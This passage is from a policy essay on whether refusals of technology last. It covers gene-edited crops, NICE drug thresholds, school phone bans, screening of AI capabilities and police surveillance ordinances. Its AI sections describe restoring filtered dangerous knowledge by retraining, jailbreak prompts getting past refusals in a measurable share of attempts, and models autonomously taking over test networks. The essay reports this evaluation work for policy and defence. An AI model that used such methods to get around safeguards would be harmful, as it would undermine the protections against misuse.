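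Competition was one reason for the change. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* points out that edited plants are already on sale outside Europe, and lists greater competitiveness among the benefits of the new rules. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) goes further and calls the change inevitable. It says policymakers took seriously the warning that falling behind in gene editing would do Europe serious harm. It also attributes the change to decades of risk assessments that found no new hazards, and to surveys showing that few Europeans were still afraid of modified food.

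A ban on edited plants would also have been hard to enforce, because laboratories often cannot tell them from plants that mutated naturally. Inspectors can test a shipment for a gene from another species, but a small edit may leave nothing to test for, so they would have had to rely on growers and foreign exporters to tell the truth. This is probably the strongest argument that Europe had to change its rules, but it applies only to edits that resemble natural mutations.

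The same difficulty makes it harder for consumers to refuse. A citizens' jury in 2024 wanted food labels to list edited ingredients, but the law requires no such label for category 1. DW's *CRISPR gene-editing for crops* (2026) reports that critics think scientists still understand the effects of these methods poorly. If the critics are right, the authorities can take emergency measures against a category 1 plant, but they may have trouble finding all of it.

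### Norway's test of social benefit

Norway is outside the European Union but belongs to its single market, so European approvals normally apply there unless the government objects. Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 sets a stricter standard than European law. Officials can refuse even a safe product because, besides checking for harm to health and the environment, they must give considerable weight to whether releasing a modified organism would benefit society and promote sustainable development, and must also consider whether it is ethically justifiable.

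By 2023 Norway had allowed imports of modified cut carnations but had not approved any genetically modified food. The carnations have unusual purple flowers but no obvious benefit to society or sustainable development, so officials seem to have applied the benefit test leniently where the risk was negligible. It is therefore hard to tell how much the test has kept out and how much Norway would have refused because of risk alone. The law shows that a trading country can keep a standard like this for 30 years, although a rich country that imports much of its food gives up little by refusing a few crops.

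### Medicines in England

England's drug-funding agency, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has made far more individual decisions since it opened in 1999 than any of these governments. It measures a medicine's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, so six extra months at 80 percent of full health count as 0.4. NICE compares a new medicine with the treatment patients already get:

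cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

Suppose a medicine costs £13,200 more than the current treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs. That is £33,000 per QALY (£13,200 ÷ 0.4). Until April 2026, NICE used a standard range of £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine below the range normally passed and one above it did not. For those in between, the committee also considered factors such as uncertainty in the evidence. The medicine in the example would have failed under that range, but the range is now £25,000 to £35,000, so a committee could accept it.

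The company could also have got it accepted under the old range by cutting the price. At an extra cost of £12,000 per patient, the ratio would have been £30,000. NICE's power to refuse is therefore partly a way to bargain over price, which helps explain why it recommends 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates. It also uses a higher range, £100,000 to £300,000, for very rare diseases.

NICE has a limit because the National Health Service (NHS) has a fixed budget, so money spent on a new drug is not available for other patients. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS could produce an extra QALY through its existing services for about £13,000. If that is roughly right, spending the £13,200 in the example elsewhere would do about two and a half times as much good. The patients who would lose care if NICE accepted the drug are as hard to identify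 as the people harmed by refusal in Thierer's argument.

Drug companies had long complained that Britain paid too little. In September 2025 Merck abandoned a planned £1 billion research centre in London, and AstraZeneca paused a £200 million investment in Cambridge. President Trump wanted other rich countries to pay more for medicines and threatened heavy tariffs on imported drugs. On December 1 the British government announced the higher range as part of a deal with the United States. pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* reports that the deal would eliminate tariffs on pharmaceutical products.

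NICE (2025) said the change was designed to improve the "operating environment for pharmaceutical companies", and its chief executive said it was right for the government to decide how much to spend on health. Committees paused their work on any medicine that would fail under the old range but might pass under the new one. Ministers also took a limited power to set the range without NICE having to consult anyone. In *Changes to NICE regulations*, the UK government acknowledged concerns about political interference but went ahead.

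NICE expects to recommend only three to five more medicines a year as a result. But The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* says the NHS in England could end up spending 25 percent more on new medicines. Both figures can be right if companies also charge more for medicines that NICE would have recommended anyway. For a medicine that adds 0.4 QALYs, the highest extra cost NICE would accept rises from £12,000 to £14,000 per patient.

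NICE's limits partly survived. The institute still judges each medicine separately and can still reject one. Prices in Britain have nearly doubled since 1999, so a limit of £35,000 is stricter in real terms than £30,000 was then. But NICE lost control of its own standard. Its committees had withstood pressure over individual medicines for 26 years, and the American government and the companies got further by negotiating with ministers, who had exports and jobs to protect as well as the health budget.

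### Where refusals lasted

The table applies the tests for whether a refusal held up. All the deciding bodies survived except the Tokugawa shogunate, which fell in 1868.

| Refusal | In force? | Aim preserved? | Who bore the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese limits on using guns | About two centuries, weaker near the end | Mostly | Few people, until foreign warships came |
| American supersonic airliner | Since 1971 | Yes | Taxpayers, Boeing workers, perhaps travellers |
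| European halt on crop approvals | About five years | Partly, through labelling rules | Exporters and seed companies |
| National bans on growing MON810 | Since 2015 | Yes for fields, no for feed | Farmers troubled by borers |
| NICE's £20,000 to £30,000 range | Until April 2026 | Partly | Patients refused a medicine |

Refusals lasted longest when the technology gave rivals little advantage over the refuser. Concorde lost money, and Spanish farmers with better corn did not put French farmers out of business. Refusals also lasted longer when the refuser could get most of the benefit another way, as European livestock farmers did by importing feed. Japan's neglect of military technology ended within a few years of a serious threat, when the only comparable substitute was buying foreign guns.

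Bargaining power seems to matter as well. Europe lost a trade case but was a large enough market to go on refusing most of the crops, while Britain, negotiating alone with the United States, raised its limit before the tariffs had done much damage. But the two disputes also differed in other ways. American farmers could sell their corn to many other countries, and Britain's own important drug industry wanted the higher prices.

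Five refusals cannot establish any of this, especially since they were included in the table because they are well known. Perrin's story circulated for decades among people who wanted an example of a country giving up a weapon. Maas has a much longer list of cases of restraint, but he calls its ratings of their strength subjective. A list of famous successes can also be misleading about how often refusals fail. If every refusal had a 5 percent chance of ending each year, only about 36 percent would last 20 years, but someone who collected only the refusals still in force would find no failures.

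A fair sample would select refusals without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could take every refusal by a particular body over a fixed period and record when and why each one ended. They would have to count the European opt-outs as having lasted at least 11 years, since nobody knows when they will end. They would also have to avoid treating 19 requests made under one law in one year as 19 independent cases. Someone other than the person recording the outcomes should judge how much pressure each refusal faced, because a person who knows that a refusal survived might assume the pressure was weak.

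NICE's files would be a good place to start. It rejects about six or seven medicines a year, with published reasons, and many of them are sold in countries that decided differently. Researchers could find out how often it later reversed a rejection, and whether the price had fallen, the evidence had improved or the limit had changed. Weapons would be much harder to study because governments keep many of those decisions secret, so researchers would have to draw a sample from budgets and archives.

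## Can an AI capability be singled out and judged before it spreads?

NICE can reject a medicine because each medicine is a separate product that companies have to test on patients before the committee meets. A body that wanted to screen AI would likewise need to be able to separate one capability from the rest and know enough about it to judge it.

The *Collingridge dilemma*, set out in *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980), is that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change once people know them. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, adds that a government in this position may expose its citizens to risk by regulating too little, or drive innovation abroad by regulating too much.

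*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains the dilemma as a tension between what people need to understand a technology and what they need to control it. Control takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. When a technology is widely used, there is plenty of evidence about it, but many customers and businesses would lose something if it went away, so political support for controlling it is hardest to find when the evidence is best.

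The Amish mostly deal with Collingridge's dilemma by waiting to see what a technology does to their neighbours. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Danish panels tried to learn enough in advance. Collingridge put less faith in prediction and wanted people to keep technologies easy to change, so that they could act on whatever they learned. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he never called the dilemma insurmountable.

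### Letting other people go first

Waiting works for a congregation or a school. If a school puts off buying AI tutors for three years, it can see whether pupils elsewhere learned anything from them. Its own pupils lose at most three years with a better tutor, and AI tutors used in the next town cannot harm them in the meantime.

But somebody has to go first, and a developer whose new model can break into company networks has no neighbour to watch. Neither does the government that has to decide what to do about it. The targets of criminals who use such a model can't choose to wait either, because a thief can use AI to steal patients' records from a hospital that refuses to use it.

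*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a general case for acting early. When harm spreads quickly from one system to another, a government may be able to prevent it by acting on limited information. If it waits to learn more, it may be too late for any measure to work. But a government that acts on little information will sometimes stop things that would have done no harm, which is Thierer's complaint.

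The full effects of AI could also take a very long time to appear. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity changed warfare. They class electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies for its full benefit. Electrical inventions took decades to spread through the armed forces, and observers in the 1980s were still complaining that computers had not raised productivity. A particular harmful capability can arrive much sooner, so a government might have to judge it long before understanding AI's effects on the economy.

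### Phones in schools

Schools that restrict phones are withdrawing a technology after nearly everyone has adopted it. Barshay (2026) reports in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* that at least 40 American states have banned or restricted phones during the school day since 2023. Most acted before there was any national evidence on whether restrictions worked.

*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one strict method, in which students keep their phones in magnetically locked pouches all day. The study covered more than 43,000 middle and high schools over three years, according to *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026). The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before starting the analysis, which made it harder for them to search for a favorable result.

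The researchers compared changes at schools that adopted pouches with changes over the same period at schools that did not. If disciplinary incidents rose by 8 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the pouches would be 3 percentage points, assuming the first group would have seen a 5 percent rise without them. Because schools adopted the pouches in different years, the researchers could also follow what happened in the first, second and third years of a ban.

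The pouches reduced phone use, as measured by phone location signals and teachers' reports. In the first year, though, disciplinary incidents rose and students' well-being fell. The discipline problems then faded, and by the third year well-being was higher than before the ban. Average test scores hardly changed, with small gains in high schools, mainly in mathematics, and small losses in middle schools. Allcott and colleagues found little evidence of effects on attendance, students' self-reported attention, or perceived online bullying.

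A later study, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026), found a small academic gain. It followed about 3.3 million students individually, whereas the earlier researchers had only school averages. It estimated that pouches added about 0.01 standard deviations a year to growth in reading and mathematics, which the researchers equate to one or two weeks of teaching. Barshay puts the combined figure at 0.0087 and calls it tiny. Thomas Kane, one of the researchers, told her that a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring that raises scores by much more costs thousands of dollars per student.

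Both have a point. American eighth-graders' scores on a national test fell by roughly 0.3 standard deviations between 2013 and 2024. At a gain of 0.0087 standard deviations a year, schools would need more than 30 years to recover that loss, even if the gains kept adding up. But an inexpensive measure can be worthwhile even if its effect is small, and a school may want its students to talk to each other at lunch whatever happens to their scores.

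A school that reviewed its ban after one year would have found more trouble and unhappier students, and might well have dropped it. A twice-yearly review like the Amish one would also have come too soon. The research also depended on schools making different choices, because nobody could have made the comparison if every school had adopted pouches on the same day. Burland and colleagues were much less sure about the effects of statewide bans, because the states that adopted them had already been following different trends from the rest.

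Phones are also unusually easy to withdraw, and few AI capabilities are likely to be as easy. A school can put phones in pouches and return them at the end of the day. It also doesn't fall behind schools that allow phones, because a ban has so little effect on scores in either direction.

### The argument that AI cannot be taken in parts

People who doubt that anyone could screen AI one capability at a time can put their case as four premises:

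1. One model carries many capabilities, so anyone who accepts the model accepts them all.
2. Wanted and unwanted capabilities draw on the same skills, so a developer cannot remove one and keep the other.
3. Capabilities appear without anyone seeking them, so nobody can judge them beforehand.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so judging them afterwards is too late.

If all four claims held without exception, a society would have to accept or refuse AI as a whole. The claims about capabilities nobody sought and weights that can't be recalled apply the Collingridge dilemma to AI. The other two are about whether there is a separate capability to judge at all.

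A single AI model has many capabilities. For example, the same chatbot can draft a contract and explain a virus. Ding and Dafoe say that general-purpose technologies "cannot be judged on their own merits alone", because their benefits come from improvements across many other industries. They contrast these technologies with nuclear fission, which had a fairly narrow set of military applications.

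It is hard to give a single verdict on a general-purpose AI model, but people can still judge its individual uses. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, and Amish churches have spent a century deciding which appliances may run on it. A school could similarly accept an AI service that transcribes lessons and refuse one that writes essays, even if both use the same model.

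That freedom is not much help against criminals, who will use any capability the model has, so it matters whether a developer can remove one.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by leaving that subject out of its training data. The researchers came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by leading companies' standards.

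The team chose biology that might help someone make a weapon, and used a harmless stand-in for it, the knowledge covered by a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio, such as virology and methods for editing viruses. A program first searched the training documents for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of the documents contained few enough of these terms to stay in. In the stricter version, the team removed all the rest. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and let nearly half of them back in. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

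Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for guessing randomly among the four choices. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the answers with each other. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

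The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Most safeguards that developers add at the end of training fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the team had removed.

That attack is still modest in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the text would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, since the creators of the WMDP tests and data reported spending over $200,000. But O'Brien's team admits that nobody knows how much text a determined attacker would need.

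The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous topics well when shown a passage that contained the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A model connected to a search engine might therefore look up some of what its developers left out, although a person with the same search engine could too.

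The experiment is good evidence that a developer can sometimes remove one capability and keep the rest. It is much weaker evidence that this would work for the best models of late 2026. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right, so none of its models was competitive even with others of the same size. Answering questions about viruses is also very different from growing one. And a model strong enough to do original research might work out some of the missing facts, which a model of this size could hardly have done.

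Filtering training data probably works for some capabilities and not others. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, hacking will be hard to filter out. A model finds flaws in software largely by understanding software, so removing everything that teaches programming would also remove one of the main things customers pay for.

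Someone also has to decide which material counts as dangerous. The team took its definition from an existing test and erred on the side of removing too much, so it removed harmless biology as well. A vaccine researcher might draw the line elsewhere. At the time, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their own training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how much.

### Restricting access by user

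A developer that cannot remove a capability without ruining the model can still control who gets to use it. For example, OpenAI places tighter limits on its GPT-6 Astra model for accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse these users a broader range of requests that might help with a cyberattack, and it also monitors more of what they do.

The approach avoids the problem of shared skills by letting an AI company help a firm's security team while refusing a suspected thief. But it leaves the AI company to decide whom to trust, and both may send in the same piece of software and ask what is wrong with it. A thief with a new account and a plausible story may be accepted, while a student learning about security or a small firm with no track record may be refused.

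Refusals also have to work. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, a large improvement on the 59 percent refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse 8.5 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 36 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a company that monitors its accounts may notice the failed attempts before one succeeds, which makes monitoring at least as important as refusals.

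Developers could combine the two methods. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training and keep the material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user, such as a vaccine laboratory. The main weakness of filtering is that models can still use material they are shown, and this approach would turn that into an advantage. It works only while the company keeps the model's weights private, because anyone with a copy could connect it to any database.

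### How quickly a verdict goes out of date

Cybersecurity provides good evidence that AI capabilities appear without developers seeking them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. On that view, a company that only wanted a model to program better would also make it better at cyberattacks.

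AISI's own tests show how this makes it hard to keep a verdict up to date. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, ending in the takeover of a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not be sure about well-defended ones.

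The institute then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A regulator that had approved "Claude Mythos Preview" based on the first result would also have approved the stronger version without testing it.

By December AISI had built a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an enterprise network whose design had passed through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that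 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded three-quarters of the time would have only about a 3 percent chance of 12 straight successes.

The result has limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra still could not solve any of the company's most difficult challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 percent on challenges rated hard and only 30 percent on those rated medium, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model.

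Even so, AI models went from occasional success against a weak network to repeated success against a strong one in less than eight months. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI, which ran the tests, had thought the new one would hold "for a lot longer."

Its forecasts of the general trend had aged just as badly. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that as well. The difference matters a lot for planning. If the length of tasks doubles every *d* months, it grows over *m* months by a factor of

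2^(*m*/*d*).

The tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year if their length doubled every 8 months, and nearly six times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, they would become about 14 times as long during an 18-month study, which is typical of the Office of Technology Assessment.

AISI acknowledges that these estimates are rough. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and its limit on computing per task means the results understate what the best models can do. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the finding of rapid growth doesn't depend on one model.

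The AISI statements that went out of date were mostly about what models could not do, or might not be able to do. Its April finding that Mythos Preview could take over a weak network is still true in December. A screening body could therefore treat a finding that a model can do something as settled, and let a finding that no model can do it expire after a few months. It should also specify the model version and amount of computing that each verdict applies to.

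The hacking ability was also expected. In April AISI predicted that more models with such abilities would follow, though it didn't know when, and said it would build better-defended test networks. That prediction is enough to justify telling companies to fix their defences, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre keeps doing, but a regulator that wants to decide on a capability before it exists would need to know more.

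### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, so the time a society has to judge a capability depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In tests during 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It warns that these measurements do not show how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

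Those months are the closest AI comes to a trial period. While only closed models have a capability, a company can restrict it by user, testers can study it, and software makers can use it to find and repair their own flaws before thieves get hold of it. Refusing the capability altogether would waste that chance. But the trial period ends when somebody else publishes the weights of a comparable model, whether or not anyone has judged the capability by then.

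Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data helps most when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which can't be recalled. Publishing would be less risky because the model would still lack most of that knowledge after release. But every developer of a capable open-weight model would have to filter out the same subject, because one freely available unfiltered model would supply the knowledge the others lacked.

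### Judging capabilities or judging uses

A government that judges capabilities can act before a model reaches the public, and it has to deal with only a few developers. It can also protect people from users who ignore the law. But law-abiding users lose the capability too, and the government has to rely on tests that may be out of date within months.

Judging each use of an AI capability lets a society keep the benefits and learn from experience, as schools have done with phones. It also suits people who disagree about values, because a hospital and a school can make different decisions about the same model. But it requires users who can be identified and will mostly obey the rules, so it might work for a police force but won't work for thieves.

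The table shows where this leaves four kinds of risk.

| Risk | Could a developer remove the capability? | Would a rule about use reach the people who do harm? | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Partly, by filtering | No | Judging the capability |
| Breaking into networks | Probably not without harming programming | No | Restricting access by user, and repairing flaws early |
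| Face recognition by police | Yes, but other users would lose it | Yes, if courts can check | Judging the use |
| Pupils using chatbots for schoolwork | Hardly, since it is ordinary writing | Mostly, in class; much less at home | Judging the use, school by school |

The case for judging the capability is strongest for biological weapons. A single misuse could kill many people, few honest users need the most dangerous details, and filtering seems to have few drawbacks. However, the evidence still comes largely from small models and multiple-choice questions. For hacking, judging either the capability or the use is not enough alone, and deciding access user by user is the best available option, mainly because it gains time. For police and schools, judging the use is clearly better, because the capability has many harmless applications and somebody is in charge of the place where people use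 it.

Experiments could settle some of this. A leading developer could train two large models that differ only in that one is trained without the dangerous biology. Independent specialists, given search tools and time to retrain the models, could then try to get useful help from each. If the filtered model helped them nearly as much, the case for judging capabilities individually would lose its best example. The developer could also leave out material on attacking computers and measure how much worse the model became at ordinary programming. If it became only slightly worse, hacking would be easier to separate from programming than it looks.

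Evaluating access by user would require companies to tell outside researchers how often accounts they trusted turned out to belong to attackers, and how often they refused people with honest purposes. AISI could write down, before each new test, how long it expects the test to last. After ten or so forecasts, it would be clearer how far ahead a screening body can hope to predict.

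## Have public limits on uses of AI held?

Rules about use suit a police force because it answers to the elected officials who approve its budget. American cities and counties have made such rules for surveillance technology since 2016, and the European Union has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Both systems combine outright bans with duties to assess a technology before using it, so we can compare how well bans and assessment duties last.

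### How a city council screens police technology

In June 2016 Santa Clara County, California, became the first place in the country to make its elected board vote on each surveillance technology. By January 2022, 22 cities and counties had similar laws. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, most of these laws make the police write an impact report and a use policy for each new technology. Almost all require the elected body to approve the purchase.

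San Diego's council gave final approval to its surveillance technology ordinance in August 2022. According to *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (Wray, 2022), city staff first hold meetings in the neighbourhoods where they want to use the technology, then submit an impact report and a proposed use policy to a Privacy Advisory Board, which reviews them before the council votes. The rules also cover equipment the police already had, and the council reviews every approved technology once a year. Under the city's 2024 amendments, the council must consider whether an effective alternative would cost less and do less harm to civil liberties. Gizmodo reported that the ordinance exempts urgent uses and work on behalf of federal agencies.

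Oakland's council may approve a technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) emphasises that this wording puts a legal duty on the council, which an ordinary public consultation does not. But the council can still reject the advice, and the commission depends on the police for information. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of breaking the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested.

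### Almost everything passed

*Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) gives the most useful count of approvals and refusals. The advocacy group Secure Justice used it to urge Portland, Oregon, to adopt a surveillance ordinance. In the seven Californian places that had such ordinances, elected bodies had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about ten each, so the rejection rate was roughly one in 190, or half a percent. By comparison, England's NICE rejects about 9 percent of the medicines it evaluates.

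The votes may have mattered even though few proposals were rejected. Several proposals went back to staff for more work, and most policies changed before the final vote. Police departments may also have dropped ideas they expected to be rejected. But Darren Pytel, the police chief in Davis, said his council had "approved most of what we've asked for" and that the council's real goal had been disclosure. If he is right, the laws worked much like technology assessment followed by a vote.

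Even disclosure can be incomplete, because some companies use nondisclosure agreements to protect their products from scrutiny. Lawfare's summary of a study of 14 local laws calls the laws promising but urges cities to do more about such companies.

### San Diego switches off its cameras twice

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with built-in cameras, which its Sustainability Department wanted for data on traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise the cameras were there, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. Residents objected to the surveillance, and the whole system was shut off in 2020, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group in the campaign. The dispute also led to the 2022 ordinance.

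The refusal lasted about three years. In 2023 the council approved a new system that put 500 cameras on streetlights and added licence-plate readers from Flock Safety. The readers use AI to build a searchable record of every vehicle that passes.

By late 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board had doubts about the police's license plate readers. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) exists in two versions with the same date. In one, the board told the council to stop using the readers until the police had corrected their annual report, and in the other it recommended approval on condition that the police corrected it. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that in December the council approved all 54 police policies, 52 of them unanimously. The streetlight cameras and plate readers passed by 6–2 and 5–3.

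The opponents kept losing for most of the next year. In December two council members asked the police to consider companies other than Flock, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the police had quietly signed another deal with it. In June an attempt to cancel the $2 million-a-year camera contract fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego.

On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to end the programme. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report, explains that two supporters had changed their minds. Stephen Whitburn turned against the programme in October because families feared that federal immigration agents were using the cameras. Raul Campillo followed after news that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. Mayor Todd Gloria had said in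 October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", but he promised not to veto the decision. By noon the next day, all but two administrators had lost access.

The annual review guaranteed another vote on a technology the council had approved several times, though it did not change anyone's mind. The council president only had to bring the vote forward from December. Ending the programme also cost little, since the supplier agreed to remove its hardware at no cost. A city that had built its own system, or reorganised its police around one, would have found it harder to stop.

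Other cities have made different decisions about the same product. San Jose voted in March to keep its license plate readers under tighter rules, while nearby Mountain View ended its contract (KTVU, *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*, 2026). In October, Tempe became the first city in Arizona to ban all such readers (De Young, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*, 2026). Bloomington, Indiana, banned them the same month (Indiana Daily Student, *Bloomington City Council bans Flock, all automated license plate reader technology*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether these refusals will last longer than San Diego's first one.

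### The bans on face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Oakland and Berkeley soon did the same. Secure Justice notes that all three bans were pre-emptive, because no department had proposed using the technology under the new laws.

San Francisco adopted its face-recognition ban in the same ordinance that required its Board of Supervisors to approve other surveillance technology. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, a measure from Mayor London Breed that weakened the approval requirement. The police can now use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it, and they have more freedom to use drones and public cameras. The measure left the face-recognition ban in place.

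However, San Francisco police got round the ban by asking other agencies to run at least five face searches for them, the Washington Post reported in 2024. None of the searches found a match. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received results from a neighbouring town's police at least 13 times. These are small numbers for large cities, so the bans probably prevented a lot of searches. But they depended on officers choosing not to ask other police forces for help.

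New Orleans gave up more of its ban. The council prohibited face recognition in December 2020, but 19 months later, when murders were rising, it again let officers request searches to investigate violent crimes. Officers had to send the image to trained examiners at a state centre and report their requests to the council.

The police then obtained a much more powerful service without the council's approval. Project NOLA, a private non-profit group, ran more than 200 cameras that could recognise faces, and it alerted officers when someone on its watch list walked past. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025, about two years after it began and shortly after the police superintendent had suspended the alerts. The council's conditions applied to searches that the police requested, while Project NOLA's cameras searched continuously.

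A commentary from the Belfer Center had warned that a strict line between government and private use would be hard to maintain because public employees also use private tools for work. It suggested considering state and national laws and limits on private companies, such as those in Portland and New York City. Amish churches face a similar problem when an outsider runs a website for an Amish business, but they at least know about the arrangement and can decide whether to allow it.

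### Crime and politics more than competition

Competition with other cities did not lead any of these cities to change its rules. In Oakland, supporters of more Flock cameras argued that the city had too few police. Local News Matters reports that Oakland had 509 sworn officers, while a study for the council had recommended at least 877. Edward Escobar, who founded a group that supports the cameras, also hoped that reducing crime would remove any need for federal intervention. In St. Louis, Lawfare reports, resistance came from the mayor's office, which delayed a surveillance bill by at least six months, insisting that accountability for the technology should rest with the mayor.

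Cities might compete over crime if thieves preferred places without cameras. Researchers could check this by comparing car thefts in San Diego and its neighbours before and after November 2026. But a neighbour's cameras can also make it easier for a city to refuse its own, since detectives can ask the neighbour for help with a serious case. The cities therefore provide good evidence about whether a limit survives fear of crime, but very little about whether it survives competitive pressure. The European Union's rules are a better test of competitive pressure because they apply to companies that compete with foreign ones.

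### What Europe refuses and what it checks

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It originally prohibited eight practices, including scoring people by their social behaviour, inferring employees' emotions at work, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

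Companies may sell AI for a longer list of uses, classed as high-risk, only if they manage risks, check their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. These uses include choosing job applicants, assessing students and deciding who gets welfare benefits. For most of them, companies judge for themselves whether they have complied. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system. This assessment resembles San Diego's impact report, except that no elected council has to vote on it.

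The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, test them, order changes and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come closer to screening than the high-risk checks do, because an authority can refuse a particular model. They took effect on schedule, but by December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months, so there is hardly any record of how it uses them.

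### The changes of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table shows the main dates.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the changes |
|---|---|---|
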